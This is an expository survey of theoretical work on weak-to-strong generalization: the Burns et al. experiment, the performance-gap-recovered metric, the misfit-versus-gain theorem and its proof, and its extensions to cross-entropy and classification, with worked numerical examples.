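# Theoretical analyses of weak-to-strong generalization

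## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and why does it need explaining?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine-learning model trained only on the imperfect labels of a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), working at OpenAI, named the phenomenon and introduced the standard experiment for it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Since 2024 theorists have tried to prove when it should happen and when it cannot.

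Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This method relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad. If they have to judge a million lines of complicated code, they will get some of it wrong, and it then matters whether the model learns the task they intended or also learns their errors. Burns and colleagues wanted to study this problem but had no models beyond human ability to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

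### The experiment

Burns and colleagues started with pretrained models, which had learned to predict text from an enormous corpus but had not been trained for the task at hand. They trained a small one further ("fine-tuned" it) on correct labels to produce the teacher. The teacher then labelled a fresh batch of examples, and its answers, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels. A larger pretrained model, the student, was fine-tuned on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score, the ceiling, is a rough measure of what the large model can do with good supervision. Each model's true error is its error on a held-out test set with correct answers.

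They summarised each run with a ratio, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so it has recovered half. The gain, which is the teacher's true error minus the student's, is 40 − 25 = 15 points. If the recovery is zero, the student matches its teacher, and if it is negative, the student is worse.

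A recovery figure can mean very little without the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, because even a small gain produces a large ratio when that gap is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a recovery of about 1,000% for a student that beat its teacher by 0.82 of a percentage point, which puts the ceiling only about 0.08 points above the teacher.

### The results, then and since

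Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, on three kinds of task, and the results differed greatly between them. On 22 language benchmarks, covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment and recast as yes-or-no questions, plain training on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, recovery was near zero for the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given chess teacher, bigger students recovered less, the reverse of the pattern on the language tasks.

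The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. This task is closest to the original worry because it is a central step in training from human feedback. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%.

Some changes to the training helped. One added a term to the objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it had little effect or did some harm. None of the methods worked on every task.

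Those 2023 numbers come from models that have long been superseded, but the basic effect has held up on language benchmarks. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters teach a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, and found positive recovery on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Its attempts to enlarge the effect mostly failed. Even the confidence term beat the ordinary loss on only 16 of the 21, which was not statistically significant, though the models may have been too small for that term to matter much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a confidence-weighted objective on 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the original tasks. On average the teachers scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, a recovery of about 46%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization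 with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the experiment to interactive tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, where students also consistently outperformed their teachers.

Reward modelling has remained difficult. When Le and colleagues trained reward models in the plain way, a Llama student beat its teacher on all six datasets, by between one and five points, but a Qwen3 student beat its teacher on only three. The gains also did not always transfer to other datasets. The Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

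The highest recent figure, which calls for the most caution, comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to a team of AI agents at Anthropic. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and had reached a recovery of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97 within five days. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels, and such feedback isn't available when no supervisor knows the right answer. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

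### The copying puzzle

Training one model on another's output was an old idea by 2023. In knowledge distillation, a student (usually a smaller model) learns to reproduce the predictions of a more accurate teacher. In self-training, a model that has learned from a few labelled examples labels a larger pool, and then it or a successor trains on those labels. Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998, uses two models that work from different parts of each example, such as the text of a web page and the text of the links pointing to it, and each supplies labels for the other. Burns and colleagues note that some earlier students had been at least as capable as their teachers. Those students started from random weights and had correct labels to learn from. Distillation aims for the student to copy its teacher, but a pretrained student that has only a much weaker model's labels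 fails if it does so.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its training loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels in its training data. The student's labels are the teacher's answers, so its training loss is lowest when it reproduces those answers, including the mistakes.

Take the teacher from the earlier example, right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student that is right on 75. One way for the student to get there is to agree with the teacher on 50 of its right answers and on 15 of its 40 wrong ones, which gives 50 + 25 = 75 correct. Compare it with a perfect copy of the teacher and with a model that never errs:

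| Model | Disagreement with the weak labels | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the teacher | 0% | 40% |
| The student | 35% | 25% |
| A model that is always right | 40% | 0% |

Ranked by fit to the weak labels, the flawless model comes last.

More data makes this worse. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, naive training should lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. A student that has learned how its teacher errs will err in the same way on new examples, which differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples because it has memorised individual training examples. According to EleutherAI, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at lowering its own training loss.

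The problem is visible in real training runs. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. When Burns and colleagues stopped each run at its peak true accuracy, which is cheating because it requires correct labels, recovery rose by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks.

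Training on a weaker teacher's predictions can also hurt newer reasoning models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student to match the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the teacher scored 51.3, and the student fell from 56.7 to about 50. The student rose to 63.1 when the training instead transferred only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher's predictions. This student already outscored its teacher before training, so it had more to lose than a freshly pretrained model would, but the pull towards the teacher's level is the same.

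### What could stop the copying

If a student outperforms its teacher, something must have kept it from copying the teacher exactly. Either the student cannot represent the teacher's mistakes, or it can but does not learn them in training. A toy problem shows how each might happen.

Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x and the only inputs are x = 1 and x = −1. The teacher uses 2x + 1, so it labels these inputs 3 and −1 instead of 2 and −2, and its mean squared error is 1. The student can learn only rules of the form wx. No such rule can reproduce the teacher's constant offset, and the best fit to the teacher's labels is w = 2, which is the correct rule. The student's training loss is therefore 1, but its true error is 0. If the teacher's rule were 3x instead, the student would fit it perfectly and have the same error as the teacher.

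The student class is the set of functions that the student can reach during training, which here is all straight lines through the origin. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the correct function. It holds in the toy problem, but the 3x teacher shows that it is not enough by itself. The class must also exclude at least some of the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) includes, in its short survey of the theory, a 2024 framework that relies on the student's inability to fit the teacher's errors.

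A student that learns wx + b can copy the teacher exactly, with w = 2 and b = 1, and minimising the training loss alone produces that copy. Adding a penalty of 9b² to the mean squared loss shrinks the best value of b to 0.1, which reduces the true error to 0.01. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, a general name for methods that keep training from reaching the closest possible fit. Stopping early is another form. But the penalty has to apply to the right parameter. If w is penalised equally, it shrinks to 0.2 and the true error rises to 3.25, more than three times the teacher's.

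Pretraining is the usual explanation for why a real student's training would be biased against the teacher's mistakes and not against the truth. EleutherAI offers a Bayesian version, in which the weak labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's flawed rule than for the correct one, but the pretrained student begins with a higher prior on the correct one. That would explain why modest training can work better than thorough training. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes from its error bounds that excessive optimisation on weak labels can undo the student's advantage. Experimental support for the role of pretraining comes from *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 154 successive snapshots of one model's pretraining and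 found that the effect was essentially absent in roughly the first 15 and appeared later.

### Representations and kinds of error

A neural network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features or representation, and a simple final layer combines them into an answer. Much of the theory keeps the pretrained representation fixed and trains only the final layer. The student class is then the set of functions w·φ(x), one for each choice of weights w, and training with squared loss is linear regression. The first toy student is the special case φ(x) = x.

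Full fine-tuning changes the features too. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72% by training only the final layer on correct labels and 82% by fine-tuning the whole model on them. They take this to mean that, for most of the tasks, the best solution is not completely linear in the frozen final features, so realizability fails for the final layer alone. When they first fine-tuned on weak labels and then trained only a final layer on correct ones, accuracy reached 78%, so even faulty labels had made the features more useful. A theorem about frozen features cannot capture that improvement, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* gives the restriction to linear models as one of its main objections to earlier theory.

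The teacher's errors need dividing up as well. Imagine training the same small model many times, each time on a different sample of correctly labelled data. For a given input x the runs produce somewhat different predictions t(x), and their average squared distance from the correct value f(x) splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t(x)-f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[t(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[t(x)]$$

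The first part is the squared bias, the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, the average squared distance of individual teachers' predictions from that average. If the correct value is 10 and two equally likely teachers predict 11 and 15, the average prediction is 13, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 4. Their sum, 13, equals the mean of the two teachers' squared errors, 1 and 25.

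Averaging over many such teachers would remove the variance but not the bias. The bias is systematic error that every teacher of that kind shares, and a student may learn it as easily as the task itself, as with the rule 3x. In tests with synthetic labels, Burns and colleagues found larger gains when the errors were harder to imitate. The variance seems easier to remove, but a student normally has only one teacher, so it learns from only one draw of that teacher's random errors.

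## Does the student's disagreement with its teacher measure its improvement?

The amount of disagreement alone is a poor guide to improvement. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the student gained only 15 points from 35 disagreements with its teacher, because 10 of them replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) found a setting where the student's disagreement with its teacher is a good guide to its improvement. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared distance from the correct one. The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit.

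If the misfit measured the student's improvement in practice, it would be very useful, because anyone who can run both models can compute it without knowing any correct answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold.

### The theorem and its proof

Write f(x) for the correct value at input x, t(x) for the teacher's prediction and s(x) for the trained student's. The average E now runs over inputs. Call the student class V. The theorem has three conditions:

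- V is convex, which means that if it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. The functions w·φ(x) on a frozen representation satisfy this, because averaging two of them just averages their weights.
- V contains f, which is realizability.
- The student s has the smallest misfit of any function in V. It has had enough weak labels, and enough training, to copy its teacher as closely as V allows.

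Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(t-f)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big],$$

or in words, the student's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the misfit.

The result places no condition on the teacher. It could be a small network, a list of rules or a random guess, and its errors can be arbitrarily systematic. Only the limits of the student class keep the student from copying the teacher, since training uses no early stopping or penalty to prevent it.

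The proof is easiest to see geometrically, with each function as a point and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. The student is the point of V nearest to the teacher, called the projection of t onto V. In the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the two are equal by Pythagoras' theorem.

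To prove the claim about the angle, start by splitting the teacher's error at the student's position. Since f − t = (f − s) + (s − t), squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big] + 2C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)(s-t)\big].$$

The teacher's error is the student's error plus the misfit plus 2C. The theorem therefore holds if C is not negative.

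Now move the student a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to s + λ(f − s). This new function is a weighted average of s and f. Both are in V, so by convexity the new function is too. Its misfit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s+\lambda(f-s)-t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big] + 2\lambda C + \lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big].$$

No function in V has a smaller misfit than s, so the last two terms together cannot be negative. Dividing their sum by λ gives 2C + λE[(f − s)²] ≥ 0 for every λ between 0 and 1. As λ approaches zero, the second term vanishes, which leaves C ≥ 0 and completes the proof.

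Informally, if a small step towards the truth also brought the student closer to its teacher, the student would already have taken it in training. This argument requires realizability, because if V did not contain f, a step towards the truth could lead out of V, and the student could not take it.

When the final layer is linear and unrestricted, the student can move away from the truth as well as towards it, so λ may be negative. The same argument then also gives C ≤ 0, so C is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) recovers this identity as a special case of a more general formula. For example, in the first toy problem, with truth 2x and teacher 2x + 1, the misfit and the gain were both 1.

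When the student's weights are limited, its gain over the teacher can exceed the misfit. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, the true function is x, the teacher is 4x, and the student is wx with w between 0 and 2. The student's closest match to the teacher is 2x. Measured by mean squared error, the teacher's error is 9, the student's error is 1, and the misfit between them is 4, so the gain of 8 is twice the misfit.

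### Two teachers with the same error

In a representation with three orthonormal features, each feature has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two is 0. A function is then a list of three weights, and the squared distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

Let the truth be (2, 0, 0) and the teacher (1.5, 0.5, 1). The teacher's error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. The student can use only features 1 and 2. Its closest copy of the teacher is (1.5, 0.5, 0), which leaves a misfit of 1 from the third feature. The student's true error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the gain is 1, the same as the misfit. The student drops the part of the teacher's error that it cannot represent and inherits the rest.

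A second teacher, (2, 1.22, 0), also has an error of 1.5 (1.22 is the rounded square root of 1.5), but its error lies entirely along feature 2. The student can represent this teacher perfectly and copies it, so the misfit and the gain are both 0 and the student's error is also 1.5. The theorem still holds, but here it guarantees only that the student is no worse than its teacher. Giving the student feature 3 would have had the same effect with the first teacher, because a student with more capacity can also reproduce more of its teacher's errors.

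The misfit measures improvement only if the student has been trained to copy the teacher as closely as it can. A student that learned nothing and always predicted zero would have a misfit of 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5 with the first teacher, far more than the properly trained student. Its true error would be 4, much higher than the teacher's.

Regularization can help the student, as the earlier examples showed, but it also means that the student's misfit with its teacher no longer has to equal its gain. Li and Cai give an example with a single number to predict, whose correct value is 1, and a training procedure that halves whatever label it gets. If a perfect teacher labels it 1, the student predicts 0.5, which is worse, even though the student class contains the right answer. If the teacher labels it 2, the student happens to predict the correct value.

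A large gain also doesn't guarantee a good student. The teacher (5, 0, 10) has an error of 109. Its student, (5, 0, 0), has a misfit and a gain of 100, but still has an error of 9. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for teachers that leave a large misfit. That makes sense when the teachers have equal error, but otherwise the better measure is the teacher's error minus the misfit.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

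No real student class contains the truth exactly, and no student sees unlimited labels. The second theorem of Charikar and colleagues allows for both. Let ε be the true error of the best function in V, the one that training on unlimited correct labels would find. Let the student see n weak labels, and suppose that all the functions involved are bounded. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n inputs,

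$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\mathcal{C}}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right),$$

where 𝒞 measures how complex the student class is, and the O notation hides constants that do not depend on ε or n.

The proof applies the first theorem with the best function in V in place of the truth, then bounds the error this substitution introduces. Root-mean-square distances obey the triangle inequality, so the student's distance from the truth is at most its distance from that best function plus √ε. Squaring this sum produces a product term that contains √ε, and for small ε that term dominates the added error.

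The sample terms arise in a similar way. With n labels, the trained student's misfit exceeds the smallest possible misfit by an amount of order 1/√n. Because the ideal student is a projection, the trained student's squared distance from it is also at most of that order. Converting this distance into a difference in true error takes another square root, which gives terms of order 1/n^(1/4). Halving them therefore takes 16 times as many labels.

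The square root of ε can also reduce the gain considerably, even when ε is small. Suppose the truth in the three-feature example is (2, 0, 0.1) and the teacher is still the first one. The student's class then misses the truth by only ε = 0.01. The misfit is still 1, but the teacher's error falls to 1.31 and the student's rises to 0.51, so the gain is 0.8, which is 0.2 less than before.

The other restriction is convexity, which most neural networks don't satisfy when all their weights are trained. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proved a version for average errors that needs neither convexity nor realizability but has its own leftover term.

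### What the experiments found

Charikar and colleagues first tested the prediction on synthetic data. A randomly initialised five-layer network turned 8 input numbers into 16 features, and the correct answer for each task was a random linear function of those features. The teacher's representation came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer one, both pretrained on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted the teacher's final layer to 2,000 correct labels. The teacher then labelled 2,000 fresh inputs, and they fitted the student's final layer to those labels.

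The experiment had three versions. In the first, the student had the true features, so realizability held exactly. In the second, both models had only the representations they had learned in pretraining. In the third, both representations were copies of the true network with random noise added to every weight, and the teacher's copy had five times as much noise as the student's. In all three versions, the gain was nearly equal to the misfit.

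The first version is a weak test because, with a linear final layer and the true features, gain and misfit must agree, apart from sampling error and imperfect optimisation. The other two are more informative because they show that gain and misfit can still match when the student does not fully capture the truth. They also matched when Charikar and colleagues made the student class non-convex by adding a nonlinear function after the final layer.

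Charikar and colleagues then ran experiments on real molecular data. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on chemical structures, with a new linear layer on top. The teachers were much smaller models of the same kind, with two layers and between 8 and 96 features. They were pretrained for two passes over the data, compared with MolBERT's 100. The models predicted solubility in water (the ESOL dataset), the energy change when a molecule dissolves (FreeSolv) and how readily a molecule dissolves in fats (Lipop). Charikar and colleagues plotted gain against misfit for each teacher and judged that the misfit described the gain accurately. They found largely the same trend in two language tasks, scoring pupils' essays and rating French reviews of public services.

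Their tables of averages are less flattering. If the first theorem applied exactly, no student's true error could be larger than its teacher's error minus the misfit. On Lipop it was larger for every teacher:

| Teacher's features | Teacher error − misfit | Student's true error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
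| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The excess is the amount by which the gain fell short of the misfit. It was modest on Lipop, but on ESOL it ranged from about 1.1 to 3.4, while the students' true errors were between 1.4 and 3.4. Half of the eight upper bounds on student error for ESOL were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, and Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the error terms in their second theorem cannot be negligible there. The excess could arise because the student class doesn't contain the true function or because there were too few labels, and the tables don't separate these two causes.

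Charikar and colleagues also used these figures to choose among teachers. Their rule is to train one student per teacher and keep the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. The rule selected the student with the lowest true error on both Lipop, where the chosen teacher had 96 features, and ESOL. On FreeSolv it selected the fourth-best student, which had an error of 5.00 compared with 3.84 for the best, though results there varied a lot between the three ways of splitting the data.

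This is weak evidence for the rule. Always picking the largest teacher would have led to the same choice on Lipop and ESOL, and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. The rule also requires each teacher's true error, and anyone with the correct labels to measure that can use them to test the students directly.

### When the teacher has the better representation

In the paper's most telling experiment, Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, giving the teacher the eight-layer representation and the student the two-layer one. In the noisy version, they gave the student the noisier copy. The plots mirrored the originals, with the misfit now matching the amount by which the student was *worse* than its teacher.

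A teacher with a good enough representation gives almost correct labels, so the student's misfit, meaning its disagreement with the teacher, is almost the same as its true error. The teacher also has almost no error for the student to remove.

This reversal can happen unintentionally. Charikar and colleagues restored the two-layer network as teacher and the eight-layer network as student, but cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 examples each. The two-layer teacher then learned the better representation, and the misfit again measured how much worse the student did than its teacher. They conclude that the quality of a model's representation should decide which model counts as strong, and that size or expressive power is not enough.

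The three-feature example shows how little the misfit reveals by itself. Keep the teacher at (1.5, 0.5, 1) and its student at (1.5, 0.5, 0), so that the misfit is always 1, and change only the truth:

| Truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| (2, 0, −1) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first row, the teacher's use of feature 3 is a mistake, and the student improves by dropping it. In the second, the teacher is right to use that feature, and the student loses correct information by dropping it. Each model's predictions are the same in every row, so someone without the correct answers could not tell the rows apart.

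Li and Cai express this as an exact formula for students with a linear final layer and unlimited weak labels. The gain is the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent, minus ε, the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. In the second row, the first quantity is 0 and ε is 1. The formula reduces to the misfit only under realizability, where ε is 0. Charikar and colleagues observe that the misfit always reflects a move toward the truth only if realizability holds.

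Li and Cai also show that a student can do worse than its teacher after training on the teacher's labels, even if it would beat the teacher when trained on correct labels, as the ceiling model does in the experiments. In their example, u, z and v are independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the student uses only u and z. The truth is u/2 + v and the teacher is 2u + z + v, with an error of 3.25. Trained on correct labels, the student would learn u/2 and have an error of only 1. Trained on the weak labels, it learns 2u + z, with a misfit of 1 and an error of 4.25. If the truth were −u/2 − v instead, the same student would improve on the same teacher by 3.

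A limit on ε narrows the range of possible gains. If all that is known about the truth is that ε is no larger than some value, Li and Cai's result puts the gain between

$$\text{misfit} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{misfit} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}},$$

with that value in place of ε, and every gain in this range is possible. For a misfit of 1 and a limit of 1, the range runs from −1 to 3, which are the values in the last two rows of the table. With a limit of 0.01 it runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The student is certain to have improved only if the misfit is more than four times the limit on ε. Checking that limit directly means training the student on correct labels and measuring what error remains.

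## Does the misfit result extend to classification and realistic models?

Language models are often used as classifiers, which means the model gives each possible answer a probability. It is trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is −ln q on an example where the correct answer got probability q. Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved that the misfit still gives a lower bound on the gain under this loss, but only if the student trains on an unusual objective and has a convex class, neither of which is true of ordinary classifiers.

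### Bregman divergences

The proof for squared loss relied on the geometry of squared distance. A Bregman divergence is a more general measure of difference that keeps enough of this geometry for the proof to work. Take a function ψ whose graph curves upwards everywhere and draw the tangent to the graph at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of the graph above that tangent at x:

$$D(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \psi'(y)\,(x-y).$$

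Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared distance (x − y)². For a yes-or-no question, choosing ψ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities of "yes":

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Unlike squared distance, the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.9‖0.5) is about 0.37, while KL(0.5‖0.9) is about 0.51.

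Now let f be the true probability of "yes", and let t and s be the probabilities that the teacher and student predict. A model's cross-entropy is its KL divergence from the truth, KL(f‖t) for the teacher and KL(f‖s) for the student, plus the entropy of f. The entropy cancels when we compare the two models, so the student's improvement over the teacher is the same whether we measure it by cross-entropy or by KL divergence.

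Any three points satisfy a version of the law of cosines:

$$D(f,t) = D(f,s) + D(s,t) + (f-s)\big(\psi'(s)-\psi'(t)\big).$$

The last term is the rate at which the misfit D(s, t) changes as the student starts to move towards the truth. If the student already has the smallest average misfit in a convex class that contains the truth, this rate cannot be negative on average. That gives the generalised Pythagorean inequality:

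$$\mathbb{E}[D(f,t)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[D(f,s)] + \mathbb{E}[D(s,t)].$$

The teacher's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit, as with squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also show that a student that only approximately minimizes the misfit satisfies the inequality up to a small error term. As before, the theorem requires realizability and convexity but no condition on how the teacher errs.

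### Training in reverse

Ordinary training on weak labels minimises KL(t‖s), where t is the teacher and s is the student. The theorem requires the student to minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL(s‖t), because the last term in the law of cosines comes from changing the first argument.

Ordinary and reverse training can produce different students from the same teacher. Suppose two inputs are equally common and the correct probability of "yes" is 0.9 for both. The teacher gives 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. The student must give both inputs the same probability, so the set of functions it can learn is convex and contains the correct one. Ordinary training averages the teacher's probabilities, which gives 0.7. Reverse training averages the teacher's log odds. The teacher's odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the student's odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

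| Training | Student's prediction | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, KL(s‖t) | 0.75 | 0.184 | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary, KL(t‖s) | 0.70 | 0.184 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.102 |

The advantage of reverse training is that the student's gain equals its misfit. With ordinary training, the student still improves, but by less than its misfit. However, reverse training does not always produce the better student. If the correct probability were 0.5 for both inputs, the reverse student would again gain 0.112, while the ordinary one would gain 0.168.

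The reverse objective, KL(s‖t), has two practical drawbacks. The teacher's probabilities must be strictly between 0 and 1, because the objective is infinite if the teacher assigns zero probability to an answer to which the student assigns any. The objective is also harder to optimise. When only a logistic final layer is trained, ordinary cross-entropy is a convex function of the layer's weights, so gradient descent can find the best layer. The reverse objective is not convex, so training may settle on a worse solution.

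### Mixing logistic layers

A logistic final layer computes a weighted sum of the features and squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1. The weighted sums form a convex class, but the probabilities do not. Take a single feature and two layers, one that always gives 0.5 and one whose odds of "yes" are multiplied by 9 each time the feature rises by 1:

| Feature value | First layer | Second layer | Average of the two |
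|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.744 |

A logistic layer that gives 0.5 and 0.7 at the first two values must give 0.845 at the third. So the average is not a logistic layer, and a student with only one such layer cannot represent it.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by giving the student k logistic layers on the same frozen representation. The student learns both the layers and the weights for averaging their outputs. The set of all mixtures is convex, but reaching every mixture could take one more layer than there are possible inputs. They prove that with k layers the inequality still holds up to an error of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) when there are c classes.

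The proof takes the best mixture of any size, treats its weights as probabilities and uses them to draw k layers at random. On average, the misfit of these k layers exceeds that of the full mixture by an amount of order c/k, so at least one choice of k layers does no worse than this. Converting the extra misfit into a change in true error requires a square root, which gives √(c/k). The constants grow quickly if the layers can output probabilities close to zero, so the theorem assumes that some form of regularization prevents this.

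Halving the error term requires four times as many layers. With 100 layers, √(c/k) is about 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image dataset, before including the constants. An error that large makes the guarantee of little use when the losses are only a few units.

### Testing the classification theorem

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated the synthetic experiment of Charikar and colleagues with classification tasks, using 100 mixed layers and between 2 and 100 classes. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, though the results were noisier with 100 classes.

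Mulgund and Pabbaraju then used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to teach its three larger versions on four text datasets (BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity), keeping all the representations frozen. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and as the students got larger, their misfit rose and their test loss fell. They saw the same pattern on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with AlexNet teaching two newer networks. They left out reward modelling, a fifth text task, because earlier results on its dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers were so noisy that no model seemed to beat random guessing.

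The theorem predicts that the gain is at least the misfit, apart from the error term, but in these experiments the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that realizability had failed, and found that even students trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. They then measured the errors of teacher and student against the predictions of the student trained on correct labels, instead of against the correct labels. With this change, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

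This supports their explanation, but it also changes what the gain means, because a student can move closer to the best student while moving away from the correct answers. As the number of layers, k, rose from 1 to 100, the difference between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, mostly at small values of k.

The theorem also bounds loss, not accuracy, and a student can have a lower loss than its teacher but also a lower accuracy. Suppose a teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on nine yes-or-no questions and 0.01 on a tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its average cross-entropy is 0.92. A student that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on eight of the questions and 0.4 on the other two has an average cross-entropy of 0.27, but its accuracy is only 80%. In the experiments, accuracy generally rose as the loss fell. It never dropped as student size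 increased on three of the four text datasets, and it rose on both image datasets.

### The posterior mean teacher

Mixing layers still requires a frozen representation and realizability. Xu and colleagues dropped both requirements, along with convexity, by averaging over many possible teachers instead of considering one.

If the experiment were repeated many times, with a new teacher and student each time, different teachers might sometimes produce the same student. A given student's posterior mean teacher, m, is the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. "Posterior" means that the average is conditioned on the student.

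For squared loss, fix a student and average over the teachers that could have produced it. These teachers vary around m, and their variance contributes equally to their average error and to the average misfit. Subtracting one from the other cancels the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[(t-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-t)^2] = (m-f)^2 - (s-m)^2.$$

If the student's prediction equals m, the right-hand side is just the student's own error, so the average gain equals the average misfit. If it does not, a leftover term appears. Averaging over inputs and students as well gives

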